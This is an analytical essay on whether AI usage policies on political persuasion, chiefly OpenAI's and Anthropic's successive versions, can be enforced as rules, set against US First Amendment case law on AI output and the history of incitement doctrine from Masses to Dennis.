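# Can AI usage policies on persuasion be written as enforceable rules?

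## What is a usage policy, and what would make its rules enforceable?

A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may and may not do with its models. The policies published by OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers restrict some kinds of political and deceptive messaging, but the restrictions can be hard to apply to an actual request. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for forty letters to a county newspaper, all opposing a planned dam, each in a different voice. The user may be the secretary of a residents' association whose forty members will each pick a letter, change what they dislike and sign it. Or the user may be a consultant, paid by a company that would lose business to the dam, who plans to send all forty under invented names. The request and the resulting letters would read the same in both cases.

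Few people would want to treat these two users alike. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains one clause of the company's policy, prohibits fake voter letters and other astroturfing (faked grassroots support) but permits help with a speech that a person will deliver. The consultant's use is plainly prohibited. The residents' use is harder to classify, since they are real people with real opinions, but one request produced forty texts, and OpenAI forbids "scaled" campaign messaging without giving a number. The definition of campaigning also covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures, so the clause applies if the county votes on the dam but may not apply if an agency decides, although OpenAI separately bans lobbying.

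Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead prohibits faking how widely people hold a view and hiding who sponsors a message. This prohibits the consultant's use but not the residents'. Anthropic can enforce that distinction only if it can find out which of them is using the model.

### What a usage policy is not

A usage policy is legally closer to a contract term than to a criminal code, although it also lists prohibited acts and penalties. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs, including businesses that build products on its models and those businesses' customers. A company can forbid things that no American legislature could. For example, OpenAI bars its users from campaigning for a candidate at scale, even though such campaigning is lawful. A company can also rewrite its terms at any time, and the changelog under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since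 February 2021. Both companies reserve the power to make exceptions for particular customers, and a user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake appeals to OpenAI itself. These rules apply in addition to the law, and OpenAI calls its own rules "no substitute" for it.

A usage policy is different from the model's trained behaviour, though people often confuse them. The policy sets rules for the user, while training shapes how the model responds to requests, and the two don't always match. During an earlier US election, the Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's ban on building applications for political campaigning. Using an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, its researchers generated personalised campaign ads for different kinds of voter in perhaps five minutes. Conversely, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block an output even when the user has violated nothing. Users therefore cannot tell from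 the model's response alone whether a request broke a rule.

A social platform's content rules are a closer comparison, but the platform can see the published post, the account behind it, the audience and the complaints. The AI company sees the letters being drafted and may never learn whether anyone sent them or whose names were on them. It can, however, see that all forty came from a single request, which the newspaper and the platform would have to guess from the style.

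Enforcement ranges from mild to severe. The model may refuse a request, or a separate safeguard may block an output or cut it short. The company can also act on the account, and Anthropic lists warning, throttling, limiting, suspending and terminating access. A refusal delays the residents' secretary by a few minutes, while a suspension can take away a tool on which a whole business runs, so the same degree of doubt might justify a refusal but not a suspension.

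### The vocabulary

*Persuasion* means any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether honest or not. Both sets of dam letters are persuasion, and so is a public health leaflet. *Propaganda* is harder to define, partly because people mostly use the word for the other side's material. Here it means persuasion that a state, party or other organisation spreads systematically for a cause, usually by selecting and slanting information. It can be accurate and openly attributed to its sponsor. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's current policy uses the word "propaganda".

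An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it or how many people hold the view. The consultant is running a very small one. A ministry that prints a slanted pamphlet under its own crest is producing propaganda, but this is not an influence operation because the ministry is open about being the source. Policy writers can therefore base a ban on influence operations on concealment, but to ban propaganda they would have to base the rule on something in the message or its purpose.

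Lawyers distinguish *rules* from *standards*. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as sending more than 50 messages per campaign. A standard, such as "no undue influence", leaves that judgement to whoever applies it later. Many clauses that look like rules are in practice standards. OpenAI's use of "scaled" is an example, because someone still has to decide whether 40 messages count as scaled.

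AI companies handle so many requests that they often check for violations with a *classifier*, a program that reads a request, an output or an account's activity and labels it as violating or not.

### Four tests

A company can always close an account, so in one sense every clause in its policy is enforceable. The useful sense is narrower, and four tests capture it:

1. *Clarity.* Can a user tell in advance what is forbidden?
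2. *Consistency.* Do different enforcers, given the same case, reach the same verdict?
3. *Observability.* Can the enforcer see the facts on which the rule depends?
4. *Error.* Are the mistakes few enough to accept?

A draft rule can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A ban on letters signed with invented names is clear, because the consultant knows that the names are invented, and reviewers who knew this would all agree. But the names are added after the text leaves the chatbot, so the company can't check them. The company can check a cap of 50 letters, and every reviewer will get the same count, but the cap stops an association with 60 members and allows a consultant who asks for 49 letters. Under a ban on "undue influence", reviewers can read the whole letter and still disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

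The error test covers two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a permitted use that the enforcer wrongly flags as a violation, and a *false negative* is a violation that the enforcer misses. Tightening a rule usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The acceptable error rate depends on the penalty and the timing. For example, suspending the residents' account a week before the vote does harm that a successful appeal a month later cannot undo. Consistent enforcement isn't enough, because a group of reviewers or a classifier can make the same mistake every time.

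### Why court experience bears on private rules

According to the Congressional Research Service, the First Amendment to the US Constitution stops Congress and the states from passing laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Lawyers call this restriction to government the state-action limit. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private nonprofit running public-access television channels in New York was not a state actor, and that hosting other people's speech does not by itself make a company one. A private body can be a state actor in some cases, such as when the government compels it to act as it did. Ordinarily, though, a user whom OpenAI suspends over the dam letters has no free-speech claim against OpenAI.

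A company could ignore the case law, but it would lose a good deal of evidence. American judges have spent more than a century trying to separate lawful advocacy from *incitement* (speech that urges others to break the law and that the law may punish for that reason) and from *sedition* (the old offence of stirring up hostility to, or resistance against, the government). They applied written tests after hearing opposing lawyers, and they published their reasons and dissents, so readers can see when a test produced different verdicts for similar speakers. The difficulty lay in the wording of the tests and the facts needed to apply it, so a private firm enforcing similar rules would face it too.

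The analogy is imperfect because a court can spend months on one speaker and compel witnesses to say who paid, while a classifier has only a request, perhaps some account history, and very little time. A test that judges could not apply consistently under their more favourable conditions is therefore a poor candidate for a usage policy. A test that worked in court may still fail at a company, because it relied on testimony the company won't have. But a company may reasonably tolerate more mistakes than a criminal court could, since a wrongful suspension means a lost account and a wrongful conviction can mean prison.

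### The company's own rights

The First Amendment can also protect the company against the state. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could moderate their users' posts. Two appeals courts had disagreed about the laws. SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously set both judgments aside because neither court had properly analysed a *facial* challenge, one that attacks a law as a whole. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)* explains that to win such a challenge, the industry group NetChoice had to show that a substantial number of the laws' applications were unconstitutional.

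Justice Kagan's majority opinion includes reasoning, offered as guidance, that matters for usage policies. In a passage that the digital rights group EFF quotes, she wrote that deciding which third-party speech to include in a compilation "is expressive activity of its own", and that a government order to include what a company left out interferes with that activity. Five justices, including Kagan, backed the whole opinion. Justice Alito called much of it nonbinding dicta, remarks that later courts need not follow.

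The extent of this protection is disputed. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the protected activity as curation that enforces a platform's content and community guidelines, and expects platforms to struggle to show that their other choices qualify. In August 2026, a federal district court in San Jose made a similar distinction, ruling that blocking speech is protected but recommending it isn't, according to a hostile commentary from Techdirt, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). On either view, enforcing a usage policy is close to the kind of activity that is protected. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and claims that editorial protection covers an AI firm's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

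That extension of *Moody* is an advocate's, and it has an obvious gap. *Moody* concerned feeds, where a platform selects and arranges other people's posts for an audience, whereas a model that declines to write forty letters in a private session has not compiled anything. Justice Barrett raised a second difficulty in a concurring opinion. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and let it decide what counts as hateful, and she asked whether any human had then made an expressive choice. A policy that people wrote and a classifier applies is close to her example.

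A dispute over a usage policy reached court in 2026, but the case did not resolve these questions. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the dispute centred on two restrictions in Anthropic's policy, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic would not give way on them, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). Her ruling rests on retaliation and does not depend on whether a company has the right to set its own terms of use.

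### Is AI output speech?

If a legislature copied a persuasion clause from a usage policy into a statute, a court would first have to consider whether the First Amendment covers what a model writes. Judges have mostly avoided answering that question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to a companion chatbot for months, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to call the chatbot's output speech so early in the case. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) discusses *Garcia* alongside *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT statement. That court applied ordinary defamation law and did not address whether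 the First Amendment covered the output. In July 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts.

Two cases from autumn 2026 bear on it more directly. A Minnesota law lets the state fine a company up to $500,000 each time it lets a user reach a tool that makes fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In September the district judge refused to block the law and did not decide the First Amendment issue, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended enforcement during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law imposes strict liability, so the state does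 not have to prove a guilty state of mind. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can punish it.

The other case is closer to the dam letters, because a human political speaker used AI as a tool. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new law on election deepfakes, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The state cannot enforce the law against the committee or the former lawmaker behind it (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). The order comes from one district court and protects those parties, but it fits the prediction in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) that the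 First Amendment probably covers what people use a model to create, and does not give the model speech rights of its own.

Dobson Santiago would instead base First Amendment protection on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of mail containing foreign "communist political propaganda". The senders were foreign governments, whose own rights were doubtful, and the addressees won on the basis of their right to receive the mail. By the same logic, a newspaper's readers could have a right to read the dam letters, whoever or whatever wrote them. This reasoning could turn every regulation of a chatbot into a speech case, so Dobson Santiago would protect a product's ideas but not its functional design. Dobson Santiago concedes that this distinction is weakest for a system designed to keep a lonely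 teenager engaged through manipulative language, because the defect is in what the system tells him. A statute against manipulative AI would run into the same problem. A company that bans manipulation in its usage policy avoids the constitutional question, but it still has to specify which sentences count as manipulation.

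## What do today's policies forbid, and how did the wording get there?

At the time of the 2024 US election, Anthropic and OpenAI both banned political campaigning. OpenAI still prohibits a large share of honest campaign material, while Anthropic now prohibits very little of it and relies on rules about fake identities, hidden sponsors and false information. The older versions of both policies show which wordings a company tried and gave up.

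### Anthropic's five versions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from 15 September 2023, barred businesses from using the company's model, Claude, to create "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". The same line also barred "political advocacy or lobbying" but defined neither term. These bans applied only to businesses, so a resident who used Claude from a personal account to write a letter against a dam did not break the rule, but a consultancy that wrote the same letter did. Separate rules on deception applied to everyone and covered misleading comments and reviews, disinformation campaigns, and coordinated inauthentic behaviour (accounts that work together while pretending to be independent).

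In May 2024 Anthropic said its next revision would give "greater clarity" on what lobbying and campaigning meant. The new text, effective 6 June, went further and moved the ban into the standards that bind every user. Anthropic told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", for example by soliciting votes or financial contributions. The lobbying clause also covered advocacy aimed at swaying public opinion on particular policies.

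Read literally, that text prohibited both sets of dam letters, a single honest letter from one resident, and probably a speech for a school debate. Violations were observable, since a reviewer needs only the letter to see that it opposes a dam. But the rule was too broad. The honest letter did violate it, so better detection could not have protected the resident who wrote it.

Anthropic adopted the broad ban as a precaution. Anthropic (2024) noted that this was the first American election cycle with widely available generative AI tools. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) later explained that a broad ban had seemed appropriate "given the unknown risks of AI-generated content". By then users had complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and the company dropped it from 15 September 2025.

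The replacement prohibited uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes. It also prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*), which can be entirely honest. Anthropic called the activities it still prohibited "misleading or invasive", and only "invasive" explains the targeting ban. A campaign that picked nurses out of a voter database and told them the truth about its hospital plan would have misled nobody, but it would have used their personal data to decide what to tell them.

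Anthropic's summaries of its election rules also show the change of emphasis. In 2024 the summary began with the ban on campaigning and lobbying, while in April 2026 it began with deceptive political campaigns and fake digital content.

Anthropic dropped the targeting ban on 12 November 2026, when the current version of its policy took effect. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published five weeks earlier, presented most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and the new elections section as a refocusing. But removing the ban changed what campaigns may do, just as the 2024 edit described as "clarity" had changed who was bound, so users have to compare the versions of the policy to learn what is now permitted.

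Anthropic dropped another requirement at the same time. Rijo reports that the previous version classed automatically generated content published for outside readers as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. A partisan newsletter that publishes machine-written articles every hour no longer needs an editor to check them under that rule, though it still must not mislead its readers. The same revision lets Anthropic act on a suspected violation, whereas the old text referred to violations it had learned of.

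### The section on deceptive campaigns

The main addition to the policy in November 2026 was a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Anthropic wrote it after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited these uses, but the relevant rules were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both commercial and political deception, so the same clause applies to a hotel chain that posts fake reviews and a ministry that invents grassroots supporters.

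Anthropic prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsorship, and spreading content through outlets that only appear to be independent of one another. A related clause covers attempts to influence search engines and AI systems. For example, someone might set up a dozen seemingly unconnected sites that repeat one claim, so that the claim looks well corroborated when a chatbot searches for sources. The chatbot's users could then be deceived without ever visiting the sites.

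The section also covers suppliers. A programmer who uses Claude to write software for creating astroturf accounts violates it even without drafting any messages, and so does a firm that uses Claude to market such a service. The rule applies to software "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns", so the enforcer must judge what a tool is for. A program that schedules posts for many accounts could be used by a retailer to promote its forty branches, or by a consultant to post as forty invented residents.

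Anthropic's clauses differ in the intent they require. The clause on fake personas requires a purpose of misleading people, and the clause on sponsorship covers misrepresentation and intentional concealment. The elections section, however, prohibits false or misleading information in political contexts without mentioning intent. As written, a volunteer whose leaflet mistakenly gives the wrong closing time for the polls violates it. The prohibition also covers information about parties and policies, so a leaflet claiming that a tax would destroy 4,000 jobs violates it if a reviewer finds the estimate misleading.

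Anthropic's policy also treats satire unevenly. Its disinformation section exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from the rule against impersonation. Its elections section has a similar rule against content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, but no such exemption. A labelled parody of a candidate's speech is probably safe because it doesn't falsely appear to come from the candidate, but satirists have to infer this from the rule.

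### OpenAI's campaigning clause

OpenAI reached its present wording by a different route. The earliest entry in its policy's changelog, from February 2021, clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, which is a rule about a type of product. Until October 2022, developers had to submit each application for review and wait for OpenAI to approve it. In November 2022, the company stopped requiring developers to register applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. This made an application's purpose harder to observe, because a reviewer can ask the developer about it in advance, whereas someone monitoring afterwards has to infer it from how people use the application.

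The ban that the Mozilla Foundation tested still applied to building applications for campaigning. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of policies for all its products and services, and the campaigning restrictions now apply to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

OpenAI prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization activities are efforts to discourage people from voting or taking part. The same wording was on OpenAI's site in early October 2025. It appears in a list of banned uses that also includes fraud and academic dishonesty, under a general sentence about manipulating, deceiving and exploiting people, but the clause bans even campaigning that isn't deceptive.

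OpenAI's help page about campaigning contains most of the detail. Its definition covers only "scaled" messaging about candidates, parties and ballot measures, but includes implied as well as direct advocacy. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. It also prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots and any use of its models to decide which voter or donor should receive which message.

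OpenAI prohibits individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", but it permits speeches, scripts and talking points that a person delivers. A candidate may therefore read an AI-drafted speech to two million television viewers, and 500 volunteers may read an AI-drafted script over the telephone. Sending the same words in a mass email would violate the policy.

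This is less odd given OpenAI's stated reason, which is that its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". If the worry is a sudden flood of cheap written messages, requiring a person to deliver each one would slow it much more than requiring someone to skim each one before sending it. The reason also implies that the ban is temporary, but OpenAI does not say when, or under what conditions, the public will have had enough time.

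Small campaigns will have trouble with the definition. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", and its list of prohibited examples begins simply with campaign emails, texts and direct messages. A volunteer for a school-board candidate who wants one email written for sixty neighbours could think that the definition allows it but the examples forbid it. Lobbying is even less clear, because OpenAI mentions it on the help page without defining it. A trade association's plan to influence a regulator is clearly lobbying, but a patient's letter to a health minister may not be.

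OpenAI's newest policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and keeps the campaigning clause unchanged. Its changelog entry lists new text on training other models, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access, but none on campaigning. The words "political campaigning" in the policy link to the help page, which had the same definition in its June 2026 version as in September, so that definition almost certainly still applies. It is less stable than the clause, though, because an edit to the help page could change what the clause covers and might not appear in the changelog, which records revisions of the policy.

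### Topic, scale and deception

Most of these clauses depend on one or more of three kinds of fact. *Topic clauses* depend on what a message is about, such as an election or a bill. *Scale clauses* depend on how many messages people produce and send, how automated the process is, and how closely they tailor each message to its recipient. *Deception clauses* depend on a falsehood, which may be about the source (who is speaking, who paid, or how many people agree) or about a fact (such as when the polls close).

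| Clause | Company and status | Depends on | What the enforcer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy for a candidate, party, issue or position | Anthropic, June 2024, since dropped | Topic | What the text argues |
| Lobbying | OpenAI, in force | Topic | What the text argues and who will receive it |
| Scaled messaging about a candidate, party or ballot measure | OpenAI, in force | Topic and scale | How many messages there are and how they will go out |
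| Personalised vote or campaign targeting | Anthropic, September 2025 to November 2026 | Topic and scale | Whether individual data decided who gets which message |
| Fake personas, outlets or organisations | Anthropic, in force | Deception about source | Who is really behind the message |
| False or misleading political information | Anthropic, in force | Topic and deception about fact | Whether the statement is true |
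| Automated messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin | Anthropic, in force | All three | Who will receive the messages, how many there are, and what recipients will believe about the author |

The targeting clause fits this scheme least well. It appears here with scale because it concerns how a campaign matches messages to people. But it was written to address the use of personal data, and a campaign could break it by sending one message to one voter.

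The last column matters most for enforcement. A company can usually judge the topic from the conversation alone. It can judge scale in part by counting the messages that one account generates. But a customer can spread the work over several accounts or companies, and one email can go to ten people or a million. Deception about fact is sometimes easy to check, as with polling hours, but sometimes the election is about the disputed fact itself. Deception about source is usually the hardest to detect, as with the invented names on the consultant's letters.

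Anthropic's current clauses therefore target the harm that worries people much more closely than its earlier ones did, and they do not restrict the honest resident, but they depend on facts that the company is less likely to have. OpenAI has kept a rule that it can apply to more of what it sees, but that rule also restricts honest campaigns.

Adding conditions to a rule narrows it and makes violations harder to prove. One Anthropic rule applies only to messages that are automated, are sent at scale to voters or officials, and hide that a machine produced them. Few legitimate uses will meet all of these conditions, but a customer who requests one robocall script at a time may reveal none of them.

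### Ten fundraising emails

Suppose the finance director of a state senate campaign asks a chatbot for ten versions of a fundraising email, each for a different group of voters, such as retired teachers, dairy farmers or new parents. Every version is accurate and carries the campaign's name, and the director will read all ten before sending them.

OpenAI forbids this whether or not ten counts as "scaled", because it lists campaign emails among its prohibited examples and lists segmented messages separately. The director's review makes no difference. Asking which donors should get the dairy farmers' version would be a further violation. OpenAI would allow the same director to analyse past donations for a budget, or to request a script for volunteers to read to the same donors by phone. The director could then paste the script into an email, and OpenAI would have seen only a permitted request.

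The request clearly violated Anthropic's June 2024 policy, which specifically prohibited soliciting financial contributions. Under the September 2025 wording, whether it was a violation depended on how the campaign had formed the ten groups. If staff had sorted named people by their entries in a voter database, the emails look like targeting based on individual data. If the campaign had written for broad occupations and let people choose a mailing list, the clause on such targeting probably did not apply.

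The text in force since November 2026 has no clause against campaigning, fundraising or targeting as such, so the request appears to be permitted. It must still meet several conditions, including that the messages be truthful. If the farmers' version promises to keep a subsidy that the new parents' version promises to abolish, the campaign is misleading somebody. A reviewer could notice the contradiction here because all ten versions come from one request, but not if the director had asked for them in ten separate conversations.

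Anthropic also prohibits violations of privacy law and the misuse of private information such as non-public contact details. Anthropic can see that a user has pasted in a donor list, but not how the campaign obtained it. The policy restricts compiling personal profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties only where the profiles serve some other prohibited use, so that clause doesn't stop a campaign from sorting its own supporters into groups for honest emails.

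The hardest condition to apply is the rule against automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin". A model will have written the emails, which will go to many voters under the candidate's signature. On a strict reading, the campaign conceals their origin unless it discloses the use of AI. On a narrower reading, the clause is meant for robocalls and bots that pass for people, and an email that staff have read and approved is no more deceptive than one that a speechwriter drafted.

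The narrower reading fits the rest of the policy better. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it does not generally require users to label text written with Claude's help. This revision also removed the disclosure requirement for automatically published content. But the clause's wording allows either reading, so a cautious finance director would add a line to each email saying that the campaign used AI to write it.

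## How did American courts come to define incitement?

American judges took from 1917 to 1969, and tried several tests, to settle the wording of the line between incitement and lawful advocacy. That rule is much narrower than Anthropic's rule on political campaigning, which the company has rewritten three times in two and a half years. The present wording of the incitement rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A state may punish a person for advocating lawbreaking only when the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

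### Learned Hand and *The Masses*

In the summer of 1917, a few months after the United States entered the First World War, the postmaster of New York refused to mail the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine. The new Espionage Act made it a crime to cause insubordination in the armed forces or to obstruct recruiting, and the postmaster thought the issue did both. It contained cartoons against the war and the draft, a poem honouring the jailed anarchists Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, and several paragraphs admiring men who refused to serve. The publisher went to court, and the case came before Learned Hand, a federal trial judge.

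In *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten*, Hand (1917) agreed with the postmaster that the magazine's attacks on the war would likely encourage the enemy and could make soldiers more willing to disobey. He ruled for the magazine anyway, because almost any fierce criticism of a war has such effects, and a ban based on them would end hostile criticism altogether. Most judges of the time saw no problem with such a ban, an approach that the University of Baltimore's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* calls "bad tendency".

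Hand looked at the words instead. He wrote that to counsel people to do something is to urge that it is in their interest or is their duty, and that a speaker who stops short of that has not tried to cause a violation. The editors had called the resisters heroes, but Hand found "an appreciable distance between esteem and emulation", and he found no passage that told readers to follow the resisters' example.

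Hand also limited what the government could use as evidence. The postmaster had relied partly on what he considered the magazine's subversive tone, and Hand replied that the state must "point with exactness to just that conduct which violates the law". The June and July issues had openly urged resistance to the draft, and Hand conceded that readers might remember this. But he would not hold those issues against the August issue unless its own words referred back to them. A reviewer who suspends an account because of its overall tone would fail Hand's standard.

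Hand's order had almost no practical effect. An appeals judge suspended it in August and the full appeals court reversed it in November, according to *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*, a collection of the case documents by the free-speech group FIRE. DocsTeach's *Opinion in Masses Publishing Company v. T. G. Patten* reports that the government then prosecuted seven of the magazine's staff, and that two juries in a row failed to agree on a verdict. It also reports a total of more than 2,000 arrests and 1,000 convictions under the Espionage Act.

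### Clear and present danger

Charles Schenck ran the Socialist Party's headquarters in Philadelphia. In August 1917 he had about 15,000 leaflets printed, and copies were mailed to men who had been drafted. The leaflet described conscription as despotism and told readers to assert their rights, but the only specific step it proposed was a petition to repeal the draft. A jury convicted Schenck of conspiring to obstruct recruiting.

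In *Schenck v. United States*, Holmes (1919) upheld Schenck's conviction over a leaflet, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court. He compared the leaflet to falsely shouting fire in a theatre, and asked whether the words, in their circumstances, created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress could prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree" and accepted that Schenck could lawfully have written every word in ordinary times. The same leaflet could therefore be lawful or criminal depending on when it was sent and to whom.

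This has some merit, because telling drafted men to assert their rights is different from telling the readers of a law journal to do so. But Holmes did not measure either the proximity or the degree of the danger. He cited no soldier who had refused to serve because of the leaflet, and held that the government did not have to show that anyone had. He also inferred Schenck's intent from the mailing itself, reasoning that nobody would send such a leaflet to drafted men except to influence them to obstruct the draft. On that reasoning, proof of intent adds little to proof of what the leaflet said and who received it.

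A week later, the Court extended this method to a speech that was mostly about socialism. Eugene Debs, who had won almost a million votes for president in 1912 according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Debs v. United States*, gave the speech in Canton, Ohio, in June 1918. He praised people imprisoned for opposing the draft and told his listeners they were fit for something better than "cannon fodder". In *Debs v. United States*, Holmes (1919) upheld Debs's ten-year sentence because the speech's "natural and intended effect" would be to obstruct recruiting. He held that it didn't matter whether opposing the war was the speech's main purpose or an incidental one. As evidence of intent, the Court accepted an anti-war programme that Debs had endorsed about an hour before speaking. President Harding released him in December 1921.

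Holmes applied the idea much more strictly in the autumn of 1919. Five Russian-born radicals in New York had printed leaflets against sending American troops to Russia and thrown some from a window. One leaflet, in Yiddish, told munitions workers that their bullets would kill Russian revolutionaries and called for a general strike. Clarke (1919) wrote for the majority in *Abrams et al. v. United States* that people must answer for the likely effects of their acts. A munitions strike would have hindered the war with Germany, so for legal purposes the defendants had intended to hinder it. The trial court had imposed sentences of twenty years.

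Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him. Holmes argued that a person intends a result only if it is the aim of the act. Otherwise, a patriot who persuaded the government to build fewer aeroplanes would be a criminal if the army turned out to need them. The defendants wanted to help Russia, and any harm to the war against Germany was a side effect. Holmes added that no one could suppose that "a silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed an immediate danger. In his view, Congress could restrict opinion only where a speaker threatened immediate harm or actually intended to cause it.

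The dissent is much better known today than the majority opinion, mostly for its defence of "free trade in ideas", but its relation to *Debs* matters more here. Holmes wrote that he still thought *Schenck* and *Debs* were correctly decided. Within eight months, he had applied the test he invented to uphold Debs's ten-year prison sentence and to find the New York defendants innocent. Yet their leaflets, unlike Debs's speech, had explicitly called for a strike in munitions factories. Perhaps Holmes thought a famous orator more dangerous than an anonymous leaflet writer, but in that case the test punishes people for being effective.

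### Banning a whole class of speech

In 1919 Benjamin Gitlow, the business manager of a socialist newspaper, had 16,000 copies of an issue printed that contained a "Left Wing Manifesto". The manifesto called for mass strikes that would grow into a revolution, though it also said the struggle might last for decades. A New York jury convicted him under a statute against advocating the violent overthrow of government.

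In *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Gitlow's conviction even though it acknowledged that there was no evidence his manifesto had had any effect. The majority reasoned that this made no difference. *Schenck* had concerned a law against obstructing recruiting, so the Court had to ask whether particular words threatened to obstruct it. New York's legislature had instead decided that a whole class of speech was dangerous, so the state did not have to weigh each utterance "in the nice balance of a jeweler's scale". The Court only had to decide whether Gitlow's manifesto belonged to that class.

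New York's statute worked like a topic clause in a usage policy, so it was easy to apply but covered a lot of harmless speech. Holmes, dissenting again with Brandeis, wrote that "every idea is an incitement", because anyone who believes an idea may act on it. In his view, the only difference between an opinion and an incitement in the narrower sense was "the speaker's enthusiasm for the result". If he was right, legislatures can't define incitement by its content and have to make the law depend on the danger in each case.

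In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Brandeis set out what that enquiry should involve. Anita Whitney had helped found the Communist Labor Party of California, and the state convicted her under a law against "criminal syndicalism", roughly the advocacy of violence to bring about political or industrial change. The Court upheld the conviction. Brandeis agreed with the result because Whitney hadn't asked the trial court to decide whether any clear and present danger existed, but the rest of his opinion reads more like a dissent, according to Fornieri's *Whitney v. California*. California's governor pardoned Whitney soon afterwards.

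In a passage that Today in Civil Liberties History reproduces, Brandeis required reasonable grounds to believe that the feared harm was both serious and imminent. "Men feared witches and burnt women," he wrote, to show that fear alone proves nothing. In the National Constitution Center's extract from the same opinion, he explained why the harm must be imminent. The proper remedy for bad advice is good advice, which takes time to arrive. If opponents have time to answer a speaker, the state has no need to silence him. On this view, harm is imminent if it would occur before people could reply, so the number of hours or days that counts as imminent will depend on how quickly they can answer.

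### The *Dennis* formula

Holmes and Brandeis never said how likely a danger had to be. That omission became important in 1949, when a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The trial took nine months and produced a 16,000-page record. Yet the government had no evidence that the defendants' activities had created a present danger of revolution, according to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*.

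The appeal came to Learned Hand, by then a senior appeals judge, who had to apply "clear and present danger". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that he asked how long a government must wait after discovering such a conspiracy. His test was whether, in each case, "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. He upheld the convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed them in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and a plurality of four justices adopted his wording as the rule.

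Hand's sentence is close to a formula. Let G be the gravity of the harm, P the probability that it happens, and S the loss from suppressing the speech. The state may punish the speaker if

G × P > S

Hand had used the same arithmetic in a 1947 negligence case, where a barge owner was liable if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Barges have market prices, and insurers would have some idea of how often they sink. Nobody has similar figures for revolutions, so this table uses invented ones to show how the formula works, with the loss of speech fixed at 20 units.

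| Harm the speaker advocates | Gravity (G) | Probability (P) | G × P | Result when S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecking a bulldozer | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 | Protected |
| A riot | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | Protected |
| A revolution | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Punishable |

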